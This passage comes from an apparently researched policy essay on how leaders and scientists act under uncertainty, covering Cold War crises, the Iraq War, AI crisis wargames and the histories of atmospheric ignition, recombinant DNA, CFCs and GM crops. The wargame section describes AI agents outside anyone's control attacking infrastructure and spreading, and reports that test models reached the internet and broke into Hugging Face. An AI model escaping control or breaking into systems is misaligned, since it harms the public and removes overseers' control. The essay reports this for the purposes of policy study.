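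The threat rigidity thesis is often right but hard to use for prediction. More than forty years into this research, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still ask scholars to clarify which threats make organisations rigid, and in what circumstances. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, accepts that habitual responses sometimes work, but finds that they often fail against a large threat that nobody foresaw. An AI company that has rehearsed its response to stolen passwords will probably handle a stolen password well, but it may do worse if it responds the same way to a model that is copying itself.

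### Too much doubt or too little

In *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain how doubt can lead to war. If a state could see a rival starting to build a powerful new weapon, it would threaten to attack, and the rival would not build it. When the work is secret, the rival may hope to finish before anyone notices. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

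Suppose a rival's weapon would do a state 100 units of harm, and a war to prevent it would do 20. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the weapon exists is above 20%. A state that attacked each time it put that chance at 25% would find no weapon in three wars out of four, even if its estimates were perfectly accurate.

Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller argued in 2011 that their fellow scholars of international relations pay too much attention to this kind of doubt. In their view, leaders often go to war because they are confident that they know a rival's strength or intentions, and stay confident when the evidence turns against them. Mitzen and Schweller call this misplaced certainty. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly holds that leaders are more likely to underestimate uncertainty than overestimate it.

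The best evidence that officials are too certain comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

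The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this type they came to 110%. Officials who ask only "Did China do this?" may therefore get a higher probability than if they had compared several suspects.

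Friedman's results come from quick answers to a survey, and hard questions tend to make anyone look overconfident. Real forecasts can be underconfident, as in a study he cites of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. But people in a crisis often have to rely on quick judgement, so his results are probably more relevant to them than to analysts who spend months writing a report. He also found that officials became more cautious and more accurate after spending about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants.

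### Do vague estimates make leaders cautious?

Ellsberg's urn problem suggests that leaders will be warier of acting on a vague estimate than on a precise one. Intelligence agencies worry that numbers make a guess look more solid than it is and so encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this by giving officials fictional proposals, including a raid to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65%.

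One group of 199 officials judged only the hostage raid. Those who read estimates in words rated it 5.33 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.52 among those who read numbers. They were also less willing to wait for more information (3.14 compared with 4.11). Another group of 208 officials judged three proposals. The wording made no clear difference to their support overall, although it had a similar effect on this version of the raid. So vague estimates sometimes made officials bolder, and there was no sign that such estimates made officials more cautious.

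An official can prefer a vague estimate without liking unknown odds. Someone who wants to approve a raid can take "likely" to mean 80%, which is harder to do with "65%". In 1961, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, American military planners privately gave an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described the plan as having "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed within three days.

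However, when officials in the 2017 study had to estimate probabilities themselves, they expressed more unjustified certainty in numbers than in words. Leaders can still act when estimates vary widely. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If he thought a 40% chance was enough to justify the raid, he did not need to decide which estimate was right.

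### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik two months later. American officials then had to guess how many such missiles the Soviets would build. Khrushchev boasted about mass production, and American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s.

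President Eisenhower could keep to his existing programme, speed it up moderately, or approve the crash programme that many in Congress and the military wanted. He could also try to learn more. He doubted that the United States was behind and resisted the largest demands, but he expanded missile programmes, sent medium-range missiles to Europe, and funded spy satellites. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap" and expanded the programmes again after he took office.

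By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to lower the American estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians usually put the real number at about four. The United States was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Doubt about Soviet strength had helped to justify contracts, factories and political promises, and these remained after the doubt was gone.

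Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained the reasoning behind the American missile build-up in a 1967 speech. He said there had been no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to use all its capacity to build missiles, but a planner had to prepare for "the worst plausible case". This is close to the maxmin rule. McNamara saw the build-up as insurance, and from Washington it does look like a hedge, but Moscow faced a rival building hundreds of missiles. The build-up was also an aggressive move, because doubt about the Soviet programme had helped to speed it up.

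The missile gap lasted four years, too long to be quite a crisis in Hermann's sense. The Americans had time to build satellites that could show how many missiles the Soviets had, but also to commit themselves to a response before they knew the number.

### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Many historians think that Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba partly to make up for this American lead. In September 1962, American intelligence analysts judged that he was unlikely to do so, because the Soviet Union had never done anything like it. On 16 October, Kennedy learned that a U-2 had photographed the missile sites.

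During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy did not know whether the nuclear warheads had arrived, why Khrushchev had taken the risk, or how Khrushchev would respond to force. Kennedy's advisers discussed accepting the missiles, negotiating, blockading Cuba, bombing the missile sites, and invading. Kennedy leaned towards bombing at first, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and even one that remained might destroy an American city.

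On 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. This hedge put pressure on Khrushchev and left Kennedy free to negotiate or to bomb later. But it did not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews kept working on them. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

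The Americans had underestimated the forces an invasion would have met. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times as many as the Americans had estimated. They had around a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which former American officials learned about only in 1992. The blockade was also more dangerous than it looked. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

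Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis only partly fits threat rigidity. A small group made the decisions, but it brought in outsiders and argued about alternatives for days. It had time to do so because the Soviet Union didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles. Kennedy said that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He may have been trying to make his final decision look better, but recordings of the first day's meetings show him preparing for an air strike.

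### The one percent doctrine

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Nobody knew whether they had given him any real help. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" in its response.

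Whether this makes sense depends on how much loss the response itself causes. If a nuclear attack would cause a loss of 1,000, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of 10. That easily justifies measures that cause a loss of 1, such as questioning the scientists and pressing Pakistan to hold them. The government took such measures, and investigators found no evidence that al-Qaeda had come close to having a bomb.

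A preventive war that causes a loss of 50 is harder to justify. Even if it were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worth fighting only if the chance of attack were above 5%, so even a maxmin actor who thinks the chance is between 0% and 1% will not fight. Treating 1% as a certainty, which is close to Wald's early version of the maxmin rule, raises the expected loss from an attack to 1,000, and war then appears to be the smaller loss.

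The war itself may also have a small chance of ending in disaster. The doctrine supports attack only if leaders treat the danger they want to remove as a certainty, but not the disaster the war might cause.

Suskind attributed much of the Bush administration's later conduct, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, to the doctrine. The main unknown was whether Saddam Hussein had chemical or biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The administration could contain him with sanctions, give United Nations inspectors more time, or invade. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Some aluminium tubes that analysts had taken for parts of uranium centrifuges were meant for ordinary rockets.

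Debs and Monteiro use the Iraq War as an example of a state striking because it could not see what its rival was doing, but misplaced certainty seems to explain the invasion at least as well. In August 2002, Cheney said publicly that there was no doubt that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, a much stronger claim than a 1% chance. Inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles, yet the invasion went ahead in March. Leaders who really were unsure could have learned more fairly easily by letting the inspections continue, although this would have meant keeping an army waiting in the desert. Friedman adds that senior officials were also overconfident about the invasion itself, making little systematic effort to assess its long-term risks because they assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

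### Rehearsing an AI crisis

No government has yet faced an AI crisis on the scale of these cases, so researchers have asked officials and analysts to act one out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes *Robot Insurgency*, a two-hour RAND exercise in which players took the roles of the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. RAND ran the exercise four times with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

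The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | To be deterred |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join it |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks to stop it spreading | To cooperate at once |

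The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it. Some hedged by looking for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, as Debs and Monteiro would expect. In the second half, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

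The puzzle about the culprit is no longer far-fetched. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in one of its tests had reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

In RAND's *Two Moonshots* game, players faced a rival instead of an attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs in which players received intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to build AI as capable as a human within twelve months. Players could not tell whether this was realistic. Those who believed that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The race models described earlier also link a decisive prize to a dangerous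 race.

European officials in table-top exercises had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the officials' own government had funded its developer. The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer told them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The officials also had no agreed point at which the attacks would count as a national crisis, so they lost time debating what they were facing.

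Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the groups misusing them. Their highest priority was better systems for detecting outbreaks, which would also help against natural diseases.

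In Intelligence Rising, a longer game, players act for the United States, China and leading AI companies as the technology advances over several years. People who had run it 43 times reported that races recurred and that players reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. They also saw unexpected crises change the course of a game.

These results are not reliable forecasts, because nobody dies in a game and players do not have to live with the wars they start. The organisers also choose the ambiguous event and often the options. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page mentions hundreds of simulations, but the published reports cover only a few scenarios and mostly summarise discussions without counting decisions. Games are more useful for finding out which beliefs a decision depends on, such as who launched an attack, than for estimating how often leaders would choose war. European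 Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargames for studying how AI might affect nuclear decisions. For the Los Angeles attack, an experiment could give similar groups the same facts, tell only half the groups that more attacks were likely, and compare their choices.

### When leaders wait, hedge or attack

Leaders seem most likely to delay when they disagree about what kind of problem they face and acting would harm something they value. Both conditions were present in the European exercises. Vague odds alone do not seem to cause delay. Officials who read that hostages were "likely" to be in a building knew exactly what they were being asked to approve, and they were less inclined to wait than officials who read a number.

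Cautious leaders can hedge only if they have a measure that limits the damage whichever of several explanations is true, and enough time to think of it. Kennedy had six days before he had to say anything in public, and a navy that could carry out a blockade. The players in *Robot Insurgency* wanted to shut down only the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government knew which ones those were or could switch them off. A government without such a measure is more likely to have to choose between waiting and attacking.

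Leaders are more likely to attack when they think their position is about to get worse, whether because a rival will soon have a decisive weapon or because more attacks are on the way. The losses they expect from attacking also matter. Kennedy believed that bombing Cuba might bring nuclear retaliation, and he decided against it. The Bush administration expected a short war against a weak opponent, and it invaded Iraq. Both governments feared weapons they could not fully see, so their beliefs about the consequences of attacking explain the difference much better than their doubt about the danger.

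An AI crisis could combine the worst of these conditions. If leaders believe that the first country to build a much more capable system will keep its lead, they will feel that time is running out. A cyberattack on a rival's data centre may also seem low-risk, since it need not kill anyone and the victim may not know who was responsible. But the attacker would have to guess how the rival would respond, and Friedman's findings about officials suggest that the attacker would be too sure of its guess.

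## What happened with earlier technologies whose dangers were unknown?

New technologies usually allow more time for decisions than crises do, because years can pass between the first warning and the first harm. In four well-known cases, scientists, companies and governments had to decide what to do in those years, when nobody knew how large the danger was. We now know roughly how large each one was.

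### Setting the air on fire, 1942–1946

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley to work out the theory of nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion set off enough of these reactions, their heat might set off more in the surrounding air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody had produced such temperatures on Earth, so the physicists had no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

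Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, another member, calculated that igniting the air was "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). But the physicists could not rule it out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Work on the bomb continued, and the first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the air had caught fire.

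Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. Fusion can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. In air hot enough for fusion, the nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and most of the X-rays escape. Teller and his colleagues compared the two rates and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a pessimistic value. For example, they assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided fast enough. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at around 100 billion degrees, while a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to a few million.

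This method is similar to the maxmin rule, but applies to unknown physical quantities instead of probabilities. If the worst plausible values still give a safe result, nobody needs to estimate the chance of disaster. The method offers no protection against a reaction that nobody has thought of, and the report left open a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. Bethe's argument was different and relied less on calculation. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star. Nuclear reactions would be rarer near the bomb, and even in the sun one important reaction is so slow that it would take millions of years to use up the carbon.

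The probability given in many accounts of this episode is probably not a physicist's estimate. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, which is about nine times higher. In the usual version of Buck's text, three in a million was the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition. The 1946 report gives a safety factor but no probability.

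Whether the physicists were entitled to their confidence is a separate question. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that secrecy prevented any outside review, and that people who wanted the bomb for their country were checking whether it was safe to build. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues had earlier explained why a reassuring calculation leaves some risk:

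P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the calculation. Suppose a sound calculation means no danger, but there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Serious flaws did happen. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. They had left out a reaction, which is just the kind of mistake that cautious values for the known reactions would not have caught.

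In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and confirmed that the 1946 report had exaggerated the danger. Some of the experimenters did not know the purpose of the measurements.

Before the Trinity test, a few physicists took the precaution of calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This took little effort, and the people who went ahead had come to think the danger negligible, so the test seems less of a gamble with the whole world than popular accounts often suggest. We don't know what they would have done if the calculations had stayed unclear. Compton said later that slavery under the Nazis would have been better than taking the chance, but by then he no longer had to choose. In 1942, fear of a German bomb had made delay seem very dangerous, but the test still went ahead two months after Germany surrendered.

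### Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might turn a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer, made a toxin or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until they could discuss them at an international meeting. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists disliked the request but everyone observed the pause. That can only be true of open research, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons with the new methods.

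Pausing the experiments could not show whether they were dangerous. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, asking how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". Waiting is useful only if new evidence emerges in the meantime, and here most of the evidence would have to come from the experiments themselves.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the suspected danger. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and a group of experiments to postpone.

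| Suspected danger | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | Makes a new type of organism that seems no more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Puts genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
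| High | Could make an organism that causes severe disease | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too serious for now | Copies toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous microbes | Postpone |

To use this scheme, people at Asilomar had to judge only which experiments seemed more dangerous than others, not how probable any harm was. Even these judgements would be "difficult and intuitive at first", according to the statement. The weakened bacteria were especially useful because they reduced several unknown dangers at once. If a bacterium cannot survive outside the laboratory, it matters less what its new genes would do there.

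In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines stricter than Asilomar's recommendations. The guidelines were not law, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills, including one for a complete ban until someone had assessed the risks, but passed none of them.

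The NIH then loosened the rules in steps, as Johnson (1982) records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. By 1978 the NIH had concluded that the first version was stricter than necessary, and it added a procedure for revising the rules. In January 1980 it relaxed them for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a different plan, which kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

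By 1995, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer saw this as a success for rules that started strict and changed as knowledge grew, but they were not neutral, because they had helped to organise the pause in research and the Asilomar meeting. If the experiments were never dangerous, laboratories with no special rules would have had an equally clean record. The better evidence for the Asilomar approach is that the rules did loosen within a few years. The approach cost some research time, though nobody seems to have measured how much very well.

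### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1974–1990

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They do not burn and hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that ultraviolet light would break them up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone:

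Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. But nobody had yet observed any loss. In 1976, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 7%. Later committees raised the estimate to more than 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2–4% in 1984.

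The companies that made CFCs called the theory that these chemicals damage the ozone layer unproven and asked governments to wait. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. This left critics to find the evidence while production continued.

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and CFCs were easier to replace in them than in refrigerators because other propellants were already available and often cheaper. Shoppers bought fewer sprays, one large manufacturer gave up CFCs in 1975, and the US government banned them from most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, which had large CFC producers, asked only for a 30% cut in spray-can use and a cap on the capacity to make CFCs. Makers of refrigerators and foam had no cheap alternative,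 and their use of CFCs kept growing.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to research but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in spring. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from CFCs, winds or changes in the sun had caused it. The cause was still disputed on 16 September 1987, when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which would freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century. Two weeks after the agreement, scientists who had flown through the ozone hole announced measurements that pointed strongly to chlorine.

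The Montreal Protocol was a hedge against an uncertain risk, and its negotiators expected to change it. They required a review of the science at least every four years and allowed a large majority of members to tighten the existing cuts for everyone without a new treaty. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could not gain much by leaving the cuts to others. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the date forward for richer countries.

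In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap product that brought in about 2% of its sales. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell at higher prices, but only if governments banned the cheaper gases. DuPont also feared American rules that would not apply to its European competitors, and a treaty would avoid that problem. These reasons explain its support for limits in 1986 quite well, but its 1988 announcement came so soon after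 the panel's report that the science must have had some influence too. DuPont did not have finished substitutes waiting, although some European competitors suspected it did. It had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986. The prospect of regulation thus helped to produce the substitutes, which in turn made stricter limits possible.

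CFCs did damage the ozone layer, and the damage over Antarctica was worse than anyone had predicted. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the substitutes for CFCs proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut those as well.

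### Genetically modified crops, 1996–2006

In 1996, American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale, including maize that makes its own insecticide and soybeans that survive a common weedkiller. Critics worried that the crops might cause allergies, harm wildlife, or spread their genes to other plants. Companies had tested each crop, but nobody had decades of experience with any of them.

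The United States regulated genetically modified crops under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plants. The Food and Drug Administration said in 1992 that food from a modified plant would usually need no special approval if it was much like ordinary food. By 2000, about half of American soybeans were genetically modified.

The European Union required approval for each genetically modified crop, and its member governments voted on disputed cases. It approved several up to October 1998 and then stopped. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until there were new rules on labelling and tracing these products. The pause lasted until May 2004 and is called a *de facto* moratorium because no law imposed a ban.

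The European Union and the United States had much the same evidence about the safety of genetically modified crops. The EU's own scientific committees had found no reason to expect harm from several of the crops whose approval had stalled. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU's moratorium on approvals had caused undue delay, but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

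Legal differences explain part of the split. In America a new crop could go to market unless an agency found a reason to object, while in Europe it stayed off the market until enough governments approved it. If both sides had followed Bewley's inertia rule with the same wide range of probabilities, they would have behaved roughly this way.

But the inertia rule does not explain why Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops after it had started. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. The disease has nothing to do with genetic modification, but because of it Europeans became less trusting of officials who said that food was harmless. European governments also gave up less by rejecting the crops, because most of the benefits went to farmers and seed companies, many of them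 American, and European shoppers could expect little from soybeans that were easier to weed.

American officials estimated that the moratorium cost the US about $300 million a year in lost maize exports to Europe. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from genetically modified crops was riskier than other food, though weeds that resist the weedkiller used on them had become a serious problem for farmers. The Americans turned out to be right about food safety, at least, but they had not known this in 1996.

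### Why the responses differed

| | Atmospheric ignition | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Wartime enemy | Competing laboratories | Competing producers | Exporters and seed companies |
| Cost of delay | Possibly losing the war | Lost research time | Low for spray cans, high for refrigerators | High for American farmers, low for European shoppers |
| Who had to act | A few people in one secret project | Researchers, mostly with public funding | A few large producers and dozens of governments | In Europe, enough of 15 governments to approve |
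| Substitutes | None | Weakened bacteria | Ready for spray cans, years away for refrigerators | Ordinary crops |
| Could a mistake be undone? | No | The experiments could stop, but an escaped microbe might spread | Only over decades | Farmers could stop planting, but some genes might spread |

Four cases cannot show which of these five conditions matters most, because several of them change together. Comparisons within a case are more informative. In 1978 the American government had the same theory about CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators, but it banned only their use in spray cans, which had cheap substitutes. Chlorine from either source was equally harmful, so the cost of acting must explain most of the difference.

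The threat of irreversible harm did not consistently make scientists stop. The Manhattan Project physicists never paused their work, though igniting the atmosphere would have been the least reversible mistake. Molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments over a danger that was smaller and probably easier to contain. Unlike the physicists, who thought they could not wait, the biologists had time for a few months' delay.

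Rivalry mattered less when one body could set binding rules for all the competitors. The NIH could do this for most American laboratories because it funded their work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how an advisory committee of European biologists let each country choose between the American and the British guidelines. The choice did little harm, since both sets included precautions.

The Montreal Protocol also differed from the earlier race game between two developers because the United States stood to benefit even if it acted alone. Cass Sunstein has drawn attention to an American government estimate that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would fall to about $1.4 trillion if no other country took part, so the United States wanted others to join. These figures depend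 heavily on how one values deaths far in the future, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile if the costs had been fifty times higher.

### The cases nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample, because people write much more about dangers that led to dramatic decisions than about warnings that someone checked and dropped within a week. The fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere is famous partly because the stakes were so high. If it had, nobody would have survived to write about it, so our survival is only weak evidence that the physicists' method was safe.

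A few researchers have tried to reduce the bias that comes from relying on selected cases. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, compared American and European rules for 100 risks drawn at random from nearly 3,000. Neither side was consistently more cautious between 1970 and 2004. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops, for example, but the United States was more cautious about spray cans, so either case alone would have given a misleading picture.

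In a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had regulated a danger that proved not to exist. The other 84 dangers were not necessarily real, because in some cases the evidence was still unclear and in others nobody had imposed any rules. Early fears about recombinant DNA faded with experience, but that case may not be typical. Asbestos and leaded petrol are counterexamples, since governments had warnings about both and waited decades to act.

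Hindsight also makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. If a hundred governments each accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, about 99 of them would probably look sensible afterwards. Precautions look excessive once people learn that the danger was small. The biologists at Asilomar could not have known in 1975 what they had learned by 1981, much of it from experiments that they had contained.

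### How far the cases carry over to AI

Ord warns against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to AI. He notes that the world was at total war in 1942, whereas AI involves competing companies and is not itself a weapon. In 2022, he hoped these differences would prevent the same kind of arms race. That seems less likely now that the heads of leading AI companies say they would consider a pause only if their rivals paused too.

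An even bigger difference is that the Los Alamos physicists could put an upper limit on the danger, because they had a good theory of how nuclei repel each other and how hot gases lose energy. Nobody has a theory that puts a similar limit on what the next AI model will be able to do, so a developer cannot assume the worst plausible values and show that the result is safe. Ord's advice about checking carries over better. He suggests that one team should have made the strongest case against going ahead, and that another should have studied the problem separately to see whether it reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. Neither team would need a theory of AI, although the second would need access to the model.

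Asilomar is an attractive precedent because it let research continue and loosened the rules as evidence came in. But the evidence was useful partly because the K-12 strain changed little from year to year, whereas AI models change substantially. AI is also harder to contain while still making money from it, because AI companies earn most of their revenue by letting millions of people use their models, often with access to the internet, whereas laboratories could learn what they wanted from bacteria in a sealed room.

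Berg doubted that the approach would work in a commercial field. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI research, and no public body funds enough of it to have the power that the NIH had.

The ozone treaties are a model for people who want an international agreement on AI before the science is settled. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and three co-authors proposed a framework convention on AI, to be followed by more specific protocols, the same order governments used in Vienna and Montreal. The treaties' regular reviews seem well suited to a technology that changes quickly, though every four years would be far too slow. Limits would be harder to set for AI than for CFCs. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever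 makes it, so the negotiators could count tonnes. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Spray cans could also use other propellants, whereas there is no substitute that can do what a frontier model does without its dangers.

Genetically modified crops may be the closest parallel for governments that act alone. Most countries let developers release new models without prior approval, so AI starts from the position that modified crops had in America. If Europe's experience is a guide, that policy could change without any new evidence about frontier models. A scandal over another technology that officials had called safe might be enough, especially in a country where few voters think they gain much from AI.

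## What have AI developers done when they could not rule out danger?

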